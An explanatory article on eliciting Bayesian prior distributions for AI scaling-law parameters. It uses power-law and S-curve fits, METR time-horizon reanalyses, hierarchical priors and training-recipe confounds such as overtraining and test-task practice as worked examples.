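# Eliciting prior distributions for the parameters of AI scaling-law models

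## Scaling-law models, their parameters and what a prior does

A scaling law is a formula that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to build it, such as network size, the amount of training data or the computing power used in training. Developers fit these formulas to small training runs to predict large ones, and forecasters use them to estimate what later systems will be able to do. Every scaling law contains unknown numbers, called parameters. The most important ones for a forecast are how fast performance improves and where it levels off, and data on past models often leave both uncertain.

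Bayesian statistics has a place for judgement about such unknowns: the prior distribution, which states how plausible each value of a parameter is before the data at hand come in. Prior elicitation is the work of turning an expert's beliefs into that distribution. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, the most useful review of the field, count as part of it both the questioning of the expert and whatever computation turns the answers into probabilities. (AI researchers also use "elicitation" for drawing the best performance out of a model, which is a different activity.)

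### The power law with a floor

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and proposed this formula for the loss:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

L is the loss, N the number of parameters in the network and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the loss added by using a network of limited size, and the third is the loss added by training it on limited data for a limited number of steps. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how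 fast they shrink as N and D grow. The word "parameter" has two meanings here. N counts the network's adjustable weights, often billions of them, while the scaling law has five parameters of its own, E, A, B, α and β.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports E ≈ 1.87, A ≈ 521, B ≈ 1,488 and a single exponent of about 0.353 for both parameters and tokens, for models trained on a public collection of web text. With these values, a network of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens should have a loss of about 2.56, roughly 0.7 above the floor, E. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which takes about a hundred times the compute, would lower the loss to 2.18. Another tenfold increase in both would lower it to 2.01.

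A long forecast depends mostly on the exponent. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) give the general rule that a tenfold increase in an input multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−α), and that halving the excess takes 2^(1/α) times the input. That is about seven times the input at an exponent of 0.353 and sixteen times at 0.25. Two experts who held these two values would therefore disagree by more than a factor of two about the input needed to halve the excess, and the gap would compound with every further halving. Zhao and Ren also point out that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast with logarithmic distance from the fitted runs, and that having to estimate the floor as well widens it further.

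The Hoffmann formula is still in everyday use, but its extrapolations are mediocre. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the same five parameters. *Skaling* (2026) refitted several rival laws on low-compute runs only and then predicted 112 high-compute ones. Its own formula had an average error of 0.60%, 3.9 times smaller than the Hoffmann formula's. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise found that the Hoffmann formula did worse as the compute of the test runs increased further beyond that of the fitted runs. This matters for elicitation because a prior over α is specific to that formula, and careful questioning of experts cannot correct a wrong functional form.

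### The S-curve

Most people who care about AI progress care less about loss than about scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A score cannot go below 0 or above 100%, so an S-shaped curve suits it better:

score = c / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms so that equal amounts should give equal performance. The ceiling c is the highest score the curve approaches, and it may be below 100%. The midpoint m is the value of x at which the score reaches half the ceiling. The slope k sets how steeply the curve climbs. Since ln(score / (c − score)) = k(x − m), each tenfold increase in effective compute adds k to the natural logarithm of the ratio between the score and its remaining distance from the ceiling. When c is 100%, that ratio is successes to failures, so its logarithm is the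 log-odds of success.

With a ceiling of 90%, a slope of 1.5 and a midpoint at 10^25 operations, the curve passes through 16% at 10^24, 45% at 10^25, 74% at 10^26 and 86% at 10^27. Most of the rise happens within two or three powers of ten.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) use nearly this curve in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. They found it much more stable to fit than a power law, and in their longest run a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time closely matched the results out to 100,000. They write A for the ceiling, B for the steepness and C_mid for the midpoint, which is measured in compute rather than its logarithm. If the starting score is zero, k equals B times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3B.

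A ceiling can be measured only once the curve has nearly reached it, when few people still need a forecast of it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits the same kind of curve and gives ceilings only for its smallest models, which have 20 million parameters, because no other runs got far enough to flatten out. Larger models would have needed roughly ten times the reinforcement-learning compute per run. Until a curve flattens, the estimate of its ceiling has to come largely from judgement.

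### How a prior turns into a forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes that scores on a benchmark follow an S-curve. She knows the slope and the midpoint but is unsure whether the ceiling is 60%, 80% or 100%. She assigns these values prior probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. The next model will have enough effective compute to reach three quarters of the ceiling, whatever the ceiling is, so its predicted score is 45%, 60% or 75%. Actual scores vary around the curve with a standard deviation of, say, 10 percentage points.

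The released model scores 70%. The likelihood is the probability of that result under each candidate ceiling. Only the relative sizes of the likelihoods matter, so the table uses a scale on which a perfect match would be 1. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the products to add up to 100%, which gives the posterior, the forecaster's updated belief.

| Ceiling | Prior | Score on the curve | Likelihood of a 70% score | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
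|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 45% | 0.04 | 0.009 | 1.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 0.61 | 0.303 | 52.6% |
| 100% | 30% | 75% | 0.88 | 0.265 | 45.9% |

The lowest ceiling is now very unlikely. The observed score fits a ceiling of 100% better than one of 80%, but 80% remains slightly more probable, only because the forecaster's prior favoured it. When data are this scarce, the choice of prior can determine which answer is most probable.

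The same ingredients yield a forecast before the model appears. Weighting the three curves by the prior gives an expected score of 61.5% and a 29% chance of a score above 70%. This is the prior predictive distribution: the distribution of observable results that a model and its prior imply before any data come in. Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, write it as

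p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

where y is the observable result, θ stands for the parameters, p(θ) is the prior and p(y | θ) is the probability of the result for given parameters. With three candidate ceilings the integral is a sum of three terms. Someone who follows the benchmark closely and has never heard of an S-curve can look at that 29% and call it too high or too low. If she thinks the chance is nearer 60%, the prior does not represent her view and needs to change.

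### Why experts answer questions about scores

Statisticians distinguish latent parameters, which exist within a model and nobody measures directly, from observable quantities, which people can measure and later check. Some parameters also have meaning outside their model. Mikkola and colleagues give the example of a star's weight, which means the same thing whatever statistical model an astronomer uses to estimate it. In less exact sciences, they note, a parameter often has meaning only within its own model.

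Scaling-law exponents belong in the second group. The formula used earlier to compute the losses 2.56, 2.18 and 2.01 has an exponent of 0.35. An analyst who left out the floor and fitted a bare power law to the same losses would get an exponent of about 0.07 from the first two losses and 0.04 from the last two. An expert therefore can't answer "what is the exponent?" without knowing which formula the analyst has in mind, and an expert who half-remembers a figure from a different formula could be wrong by a factor of five or more. The loss at a stated model size and amount of data, however, doesn't depend on which formula the analyst chooses.

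Joseph Kadane and colleagues gave this idea its classic form in 1980, in *Interactive Elicitation of Opinion for a Normal Linear Model*. Their reason was practical, that "even experienced observers have trouble answering questions on their beliefs about" parameters. Their method was for linear regression, in which an outcome depends on several inputs through unknown coefficients. The expert gives a median and other quantiles for the outcome at several stated values of the inputs, and the analyst works back from these to a prior for the coefficients. Winkler, Smith and Kulkarni (1978), in *Adaptive Forecasting Models Based on Predictive Distributions*, had already asked experts for distributions of the variable to be forecast, because models and parameters "are difficult to consider intuitively".

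Another argument for this approach is that experts seldom have views about combinations of parameters. If two S-curves pass through the same past scores but have different ceilings, the one with the lower ceiling needs a steeper slope. Hardly anyone could state the correlation between the ceiling c and the slope k, but answers about scores at several levels of compute provide that information indirectly.

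However, such answers are harder to convert into a prior. In the benchmark example, suppose an expert says there is a 29% chance of a score above 70%. The original prior of 20%, 50% and 30% fits her answer, but so does a prior that gives 59% to the lowest ceiling, 0% to the middle and 41% to the highest. These priors express very different beliefs about the benchmark's future. Asking for the chance of a score below 50% would help distinguish them, because the first prior implies 22% and the second 41%. The problem is worse with continuous parameters. Mikkola and colleagues explain that recovering a prior from a prior predictive distribution is an ill-posed problem, which has no dependable solution until the analyst adds assumptions, such as a smooth prior or a standard family of distributions with a few adjustable settings. In models with highly correlated parameters, quite different combinations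 of values can lead to much the same predictions.

An answer about a score also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. In the example, the forecaster's standard deviation for the next score is 14.5 points, which combines 10.5 from doubt about the ceiling with 10 from the scatter of individual results (the squares add up). Only the doubt about the ceiling belongs in the ceiling's prior, but an expert can report the total correctly without revealing how it divides. One remedy in the literature is to ask first about the mean score of many models trained with the same effective compute, and to ask about the scatter separately.

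Some experts can be asked about parameters directly. Mikkola and colleagues cite the view that economists are used to thinking in parameters and may do well with direct questions. A researcher who fits Hoffmann-style curves every week may likewise do well with direct questions about α. But the people who know most about what a benchmark measures, or about what developers will train next, are often not those researchers, and for them questions about observable quantities look clearly better. Such questions shift the difficulty from the expert to the analyst, who can use a computer to deal with it.

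*Statistical Methods for Eliciting Probability Distributions* (Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan, 2005) describes an elicitation as successful if it faithfully represents the expert's opinion, whether or not that opinion is correct. If an expert is wrong about a ceiling and her prior reproduces her error exactly, the elicitation has still succeeded.

### Where the methods come from

Formal elicitation for AI scaling laws is new, and so are the Bayesian methods that would need it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* as, to their knowledge, the first Bayesian one for extrapolating such laws, and they designed the prior themselves. Other analysts have also set their own priors. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) bases its priors for α and β on Hoffmann and colleagues,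 and centres wide priors for A and B on the values published there. For the floor it uses a "slightly optimistic" prior drawn from its authors' experience of training. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) uses broad priors chosen to cover plausible ranges of the floor, the exponent and the noise. These choices are sensible for people predicting their own next training run, but they give weaker support to a forecast about other people's systems several years out, where the data run out and the forecast depends more on the prior.

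Much of the method therefore has to come from fields that have used elicitation for longer, such as clinical research, environmental science and engineering risk. Even there, it is less settled than its long use suggests. The journal version of the review, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2024), still reports that elicitation is not a routine part of Bayesian practice. Among methods that elicit judgments about observables, its supplement lists 27 built for particular kinds of model and only one, by Hartmann and colleagues, designed to work with any model. Many of the 27 are for regression models with no unknown ceiling or floor, so an analyst would have to adapt them for an S-curve.

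## Deciding which parameters need an expert's judgement

An analyst gets a few hours of an expert's time at best, and a scaling-law model can easily have five or more parameters, so it makes sense to ask the expert only about those that other evidence can't determine. Scores already collected on a benchmark may determine some parameters, and curves from earlier benchmarks or training runs may inform others.

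To check whether the data determine a parameter, the analyst can fix it at several values, refit the other parameters each time, and compare how well the curves match the scores. If the match gets much worse away from one value, almost any reasonable prior will lead to the same answer, and no expert is needed. If very different values match equally well, the parameter is poorly identifiable. A Bayesian analyst can also refit with a different prior (a sensitivity analysis) or compare the posterior with the prior. If the two are nearly the same, the data contributed almost nothing to the posterior.

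Poor identifiability matters only if the forecast depends on the parameter. On a benchmark where the best model scores 5%, the ceiling hardly affects a forecast for the next model but greatly affects a forecast for five years ahead.

### Why early scores reveal little about the ceiling

The three S-curves in this table have different ceilings but meet at 10^22 and 10^24 operations because of their slopes (1.56, 1.50 and 1.49) and midpoints (10^24.6, 10^25 and 10^25.1 operations).

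| Effective compute | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 90% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10^23 | 4.4% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| 10^24 | 16.4% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| 10^25 | 38.5% | 45.0% | 46.6% |
| 10^26 | 53.7% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| 10^27 | 58.5% | 85.7% | 94.5% |

In the first three rows, the scores differ by at most 0.2 points. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a score near 4% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so nobody could use results from models trained with up to 10^24 operations to tell these curves apart. Even making the gap at 10^23 operations twice the standard error would take more than 50,000 questions.

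The algebra shows why. Well below the midpoint, the exponential in the formula c / (1 + exp(−k(x − m))) is much larger than 1, so

ln(score) ≈ kx + (ln c − km)

This is a straight line in x, so there are only two numbers to estimate, the slope k and the combination ln c − km. Within that combination, changes in the ceiling c and the midpoint m can offset each other. With a slope of 1.5, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint to about three times as much compute would give the same early scores. Testing more small models would measure k more precisely but still leave c unknown.

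Early data can therefore give a fairly good estimate of the slope, but not of the ceiling. The two are easiest to separate when the data lie far below the midpoint. Closer to the midpoint, the estimates of slope and ceiling depend on each other, and only scores at higher compute, or an expert's answers about those scores, can separate them.

Passing the midpoint gives only limited help in identifying the ceiling. At 10^25 operations, the curve with a 60% ceiling is visibly below the others, but the curves with 90% and 100% ceilings are still only 1.6 points apart. The gap reaches 6 points at 10^26, when both curves have already completed most of their rise.

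### Four trends that fit the same data

The best-documented case of this problem is the trend in time horizons, which is fitted against release date instead of compute. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a 50% time horizon for each AI model, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the current suite has about 230 tasks, each of which would take a person between one second and over 20 hours. For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date, which assumes exponential growth.

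*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, combines the two steps in one Bayesian model. It uses a method from educational testing to give each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and it lets ability follow one of four trends over time. A linear trend in ability means the horizon grows exponentially, and a quadratic trend makes that growth accelerate. A power law lets ability growth speed up or slow down, and a saturating trend is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

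All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about 6 points, and their Brier scores, which measure the squared error of predicted probabilities, were all about 0.067. The forecasts were far apart:

| Trend | Mean date for a one-month horizon (95% interval) | Mean date for a 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
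| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from the forecasting group AI Futures, which associates it with AI that can automate coding. The three trends that reach it have mean dates spanning two years and seven months, compared with ten months for the one-month horizon. The reanalysis concludes that, in choosing a trend, "your priors rule here".

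In the same reanalysis, the data do settle one parameter, the horizon's doubling time under the linear trend. The estimate is 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's own. An analyst who had already decided on exponential growth would gain little by asking experts for the doubling time. Experts are needed to judge how probable each trend is.

At the other extreme is a fifth trend, in which ability becomes infinite at a finite date (a singularity), and the posterior for that date barely moved from the prior. Two AI coding assistants, Codex and Claude Code, had chosen all the priors, so a forecast from this model would largely reflect a coding assistant's guess. The reanalysis did not test other priors, on the grounds that they were unlikely to matter much with so much data. That is reasonable for the doubling time but cannot be right for the date of the singularity.

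If an expert gives the saturating trend a 20% chance, there is roughly a 20% chance that the horizon never reaches 125 years, so combining the four trends into an average date is meaningless. The analyst should instead ask for the probability that the horizon reaches 125 years by a given year.

METR staff objected to parts of the reanalysis. One pointed out that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. When the reanalysis added the older AI models, the trends still scored within about 3 points of one another. However, the longer series has a kink that no single smooth trend fits well, and the extra history helps little if the underlying process changed during that period.

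The other dispute was about horizons at 80% success. The reanalysis concluded that METR's figures were about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. METR's researcher replied that this misdescribed METR's method, and the reanalysis's author conceded the point. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had confused real variation in difficulty with errors in the human times, since only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them.

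The success rates leave the size of those timing errors uncertain, but this parameter doesn't need an expert's judgement either. METR later estimated it from tasks with several human timings, or with both a timing and a researcher's estimate. About 80% of single timings fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. An analyst can build a prior for the timing errors from these figures.

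### What "weak" priors assume

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau at least as well as exponential growth. They first fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading AI models. Its midpoint, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error, while METR fits the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

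Their second model is Bayesian and separates the base abilities of a language model from its trained ability to reason step by step:

horizon = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b and r are S-curves in the release date d, each rising from 0 to 1. The curve b has the form σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ is the logistic function, and r has the same form with its own two parameters. The fitted midpoint is November 2024 for base abilities and June 2026 for reasoning. The projection stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

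Every parameter of this model has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, or N(0, 10²), and several must also be positive. Ge and colleagues describe the prior as weakly informative, a common description of priors this wide. But the model passes the parameters through nonlinear functions to produce horizons, so we need to calculate what the prior implies about horizons.

On the date that the analyst labels zero, b equals σ(δ₂). The prior gives a 65% probability that b is either below 0.01 or above 0.99 on that date, and only a 17% probability that it lies between 0.1 and 0.9. A prior that looks flat for δ₂ therefore puts most of its probability on the technology having either hardly started or almost finished.

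The midpoint of b is −δ₂/δ₁. The ratio of two normal variables with the same standard deviation has a Cauchy distribution, with half its probability between −1 and 1. If dates are in years, the prior therefore puts a 50% chance on a midpoint within one year of date zero. Raising both standard deviations from 10 to 1,000 would not change this, but it would make the rise more abrupt. Even with 10, the prior probability that b climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in under five years is 93%.

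The meaning of the prior on the plateau depends on the model's unit of time. The plateau is the highest possible horizon, γ₁(1 + γ₂), and its prior median is about 44 units. The size of the reported errors suggests that the model works in minutes. If so, the median plateau is about 44 minutes, and the prior probability of a plateau above 12 hours is less than one in 3,000. If the model works in hours, the median is about 44 hours.

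It is hard to know, without refitting the model, how much these choices shaped the published projection. Informative data can outweigh a prior, and they probably do for the midpoint of base abilities, but they can't for the height of a plateau that no AI model has reached. Ge and colleagues say openly that the model assumes there will be a plateau. They think the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come, which only people who know the field can judge. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants that no process grows forever, but knowing that growth must level off doesn't help much in deciding how high to set the plateau.

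METR accidentally included a prior of this kind in its own program. A penalty on the square of each AI model's slope (how fast success falls as tasks get longer) worked like a normal prior centred on zero and made the fitted curves too shallow. METR removed the penalty in March 2026, and the 50% horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20%.

Measurements from 2026 count against the single S-curve. In January, METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. After the correction, METR put the model's successor, Opus 4.6, at 11 hours 59 minutes, about 2.5 times as long. The ratio would probably be larger if the January figure included the correction. Both models came out after June 2025, the curve's supposed midpoint, and an S-curve can at most double after its midpoint.

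These measurements are very uncertain, though. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 35%. METR also thinks errors in task length may inflate the leading models' horizons, perhaps by about 30%, although it cannot rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction.

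These results don't really test the second model's projection, because it agreed with the exponential until July 2026. Later measurements could in principle distinguish the two projections. But METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and the closer an AI model gets to that limit, the more its measured horizon depends on the choice of curve. For now, a forecaster has to give both possibilities some probability.

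### A fitted ceiling of 104%

Benchmark scores have an upper limit, unlike time horizons, but a curve fitted without that constraint can exceed it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tracked the highest score to date on five benchmarks and fitted a logistic S-curve, a Gompertz curve (an S-curve that flattens more gradually) and a straight line to each. For HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the best fit was a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 104%.

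The estimate rests on ten points. Krakauer chose among the curves by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A lower AIC is better. The Gompertz curve had an AIC of 34.7, the logistic 35.8 and the line 37.0, and gaps that small are weak grounds for preferring one curve. The three were even closer on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the logistic had the lowest AIC and a ceiling of 94%. The straight line, which has no ceiling, fit best on two mathematics benchmarks. The two S-curves, the Gompertz and the logistic, both clearly beat the line only on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The data there show that progress is not linear, but they hardly distinguish between the two S-curves.

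A prior that allows only ceilings up to 100% rules out impossible values but adds little else. If a ceiling of 104% fits the data best and the prior is flat below 100%, the most probable ceiling becomes exactly 100% because that is where the prior stops. Judging whether the ceiling is nearer 90% or 100% still requires knowledge of the tasks.

### Priors from earlier curves

Before asking an expert, an analyst can check whether earlier curves narrow a parameter's plausible range. This works for METR's slopes. METR compared a separate slope for each AI model with one common slope, testing their predictions on groups of similar tasks left out of the fitting. The common slope predicted better than every other curve METR tried, including the separate slopes. Each AI model's data were too noisy to justify a separate slope. Shrinking the slopes towards zero had distorted the results, but shrinking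 them towards their average improved the predictions.

Statisticians usually choose a compromise between one slope for all benchmarks and a separate slope for each. In a hierarchical model, each benchmark's slope is a draw from a shared distribution whose mean and spread are estimated from the earlier curves. That distribution is the prior for the next benchmark's slope. If ten earlier slopes cluster between 1.2 and 1.8, there is little reason to ask an expert whether the next one could be 6, unless the new benchmark differs in some important way.

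Lee and colleagues built a prior over whole curves to handle double descent, in which error falls, rises and then falls again as scale increases. Simple power laws cannot reproduce this pattern. To draw a curve from the prior, a program picks one of three patterns: a continuous fall, a fall with one to three breaks, or a fall followed by a rise and another fall. It then draws each falling piece from one of two power-law families, chosen at random.

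In the first family, y = a(1/x + d)^b, the size of the exponent has a lognormal prior with a median of 0.14 and 95% of draws between 0.02 and 0.96. The second family can stay flat for a while before it starts to fall, and its median exponent is 1. Rising pieces follow an S-shaped curve. The program rescales each piece, drawing its top uniformly between 0.2 and 1.2 and its bottom uniformly between 0 and the top. It then adds noise with a typical size of about 0.02. Lee and colleagues adjusted these settings by hand until the samples looked like real curves from several fields. An automated search over the settings later improved the predictions only slightly.

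The program generated 1.6 million artificial curves to train a transformer. For each curve, the network receives the early points and assigns probabilities to the later ones. With enough training, it learns to approximate the forecast that Bayes' rule would give under this prior. It can then forecast a real curve in a single step, and nobody has to write the prior as a formula.

Lee and colleagues compared the network, which they call NSL-PFN, with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard way to draw parameter values from a posterior. On image-classification curves, the network's average error on a logarithmic scale was 0.028, against 0.042 for the best MCMC version. On double-descent curves it was 0.034 against 0.049. On machine translation the network did worse, with 0.025 against 0.014. Lee and colleagues suspect that these curves are so simple that including more exotic shapes in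 the prior makes the predictions worse. Their tests support this, since removing the rising pieces lowered the average error on language tasks from 0.019 to 0.015.

Lee and colleagues deliberately avoided training their network on curves that fall steadily and then change course without warning. When a training curve keeps falling but has breaks, the hidden part always begins after the last break. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after such a break, and that allowing for it would make the forecasts too vague to be useful. This is sensible for someone deciding whether to pay for the next training run. But using the same prior to forecast several years ahead would mean assuming that nothing unexpected happens, and the intervals would be too narrow. The chance of a later break and its likely size are therefore good questions for experts.

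*Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* uses much less information from earlier curves. Its method predicts whether a change to a recommendation system, such as a new input or a different optimiser, will lower the loss at full scale. Across more than 40 such changes, the loss nearly always followed a power law, but with different coefficients each time. The main method therefore uses only the form of the earlier curves, assumes no prior knowledge of the coefficients, and fits them to runs at 10% to 50% of full scale.

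Even over this short distance (a half-scale run uses about a quarter of the compute), some forecasts gave a high probability to the wrong outcome. The method gave one change to the HSTU model a 91% probability of lowering the loss by at least 1%, but the change raised the loss at full scale by 1%. For a change to the Wukong model, the probability of improvement was 92% after runs at up to 40% of full scale, then fell to zero when the 50% run was added. The calculation assumes that the power law is exactly right, so the probabilities leave out uncertainty about the curve itself. That uncertainty is much larger in a forecast that extends over several powers of ten.

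### When a new curve is too unlike the old ones

Borrowing from earlier curves assumes that the new curve is exchangeable with them, meaning that before seeing the results, one has no reason to expect any particular curve to differ from the rest. This assumption might hold for a new set of programming tasks with the same format and scoring as five earlier sets. It probably would not hold for a benchmark of month-long projects, because an AI model could fail at them for reasons that hardly arise in short tasks.

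In one case from the recommendation experiments, even the form of the curve failed to carry over. When film genres were added to the training data, the loss still followed a power law for larger language models, but no longer did for a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The suggested explanation is that the genres lengthened the input by about 30%, which was too much for such a small model. Trends over time can also change. METR's longer series has a kink at about the time when developers began to train models to reason, so a growth rate estimated from earlier models would have been a poor prior for later ones.

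Ceilings are harder to estimate from other benchmarks than slopes are, because the benchmarks with measured ceilings tend to be the ones that were easiest for AI models. Those ceilings may be a reasonable guide for a similar benchmark, but they are likely to be too high for one designed to be hard for current methods.

An analyst can test a borrowed prior by leaving out each earlier curve in turn, building the prior from the rest and checking how well it predicts the missing one. If the 90% intervals contain far fewer than 90% of the results, even the earlier curves differ from one another more than the prior allows, and it needs to be wider. The first few scores on a new benchmark provide another check, but mainly on the slope, because a benchmark can track its predecessors closely up to a score of 15% and still level off at 60%.

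If the comparison is doubtful, the analyst can still show the earlier curves to the expert, ask what makes the new benchmark different, and then ask how far the expert expects its scores to depart from those curves.

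## Fixing what a benchmark score means when training choices affect it

The S-curve predicts a benchmark score from effective compute alone, but two models built with the same compute can score very differently if their training recipes differ. A training recipe is all the choices in building a model other than its scale, such as the data mix, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and practice on test-like tasks. The score also depends on how a tester runs the model. An expert who forecasts a score of 60% for next year has some recipe and test procedure in mind, even if nobody has asked her which. If the analyst's curve is for a different recipe or procedure, even a careful forecast will distort the prior.

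### What moves a score besides scale

A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a test without using any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Some developers mix question-and-answer exercises into the pretraining data, and others choose the data mix by checking which one raises benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a very direct method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth, and keeps the 10% of training text that the classifier rates highest.

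Practice helps partly because a test measures familiarity with its format as well as the skill it is meant to measure. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports tests of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, on analogies in two formats over the course of its training. Early in training, the model's score rose more slowly when it had to produce the answer than when it only had to choose between given answers. The format therefore affected the slope of the training curve as well as its level.

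Leaked test items are a separate problem. If a model has memorised a tenth of the answers, a true score of 30% becomes 37%, while a true score of 80% becomes only 82%. Such a leak raises the lower part of a curve most, making it look less steep. Developers can search their own data for leaks, but outsiders can't when the training data are secret. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings.

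Many developers also train small models for much longer than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. With the fitted values quoted earlier from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal, and a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of 2.56. Training it on 2 trillion tokens takes 100 times the compute and lowers the loss to 2.28. A model of the optimal size would reach the same loss with about 18 times the original compute. Plotting the overtrained model at its actual compute therefore places it about three quarters of an order of magnitude too far to the right. If the older models in the data were compute-optimal and the newer ones were overtrained like this, a true slope of 1.0 would look like 0.63.

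Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) correct for overtraining by replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would give the same loss under the Hoffmann formula. This adjusted compute leaves out post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Post-training can raise scores greatly with little compute. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, collected published mathematics results for a 7-billion-parameter model and its fine-tuned variants, which scored 27 percentage points higher on average.

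Finally, developers choose which results to publish. If repeated runs of a test vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs averages 2.3 points above the mean, and the best of twenty averages 3.7 points above it. If developers make more attempts each year and publish only the best, part of the apparent progress comes from the extra attempts.

### Exponents that came from training settings

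Loss curves depend on training choices too, as an early disagreement about scaling showed. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that it grows as about C^0.50. If the budget grows 1,000-fold, the best model is 155 times as large under the first estimate and 32 times as large under the second.

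This exponent describes how to divide compute between parameters and tokens, whereas α and β describe how fast loss falls. The Hoffmann formula links them, with the best model size growing as C^(β/(α+β)). An exponent of 0.50 means that α and β are equal, while 0.73 would make β 2.7 times as large as α. Anyone who used Kaplan's result to set priors for α and β would have carried the disagreement into those priors.

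To find its cause, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed over 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's raw result, an exponent of 0.88 before a correction for batch size had brought it down to 0.73. Then they changed the settings step by step. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text:

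| Step | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduce Kaplan's settings | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, and tune the batch size and optimiser for each model size | 0.50 |

During the warm-up at the start of training, the size of each update gradually rises. In Kaplan's experiments, it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models had to train for longer than would otherwise have been optimal to get past it, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does. Porian and colleagues found that the learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected as the cause, made little difference.

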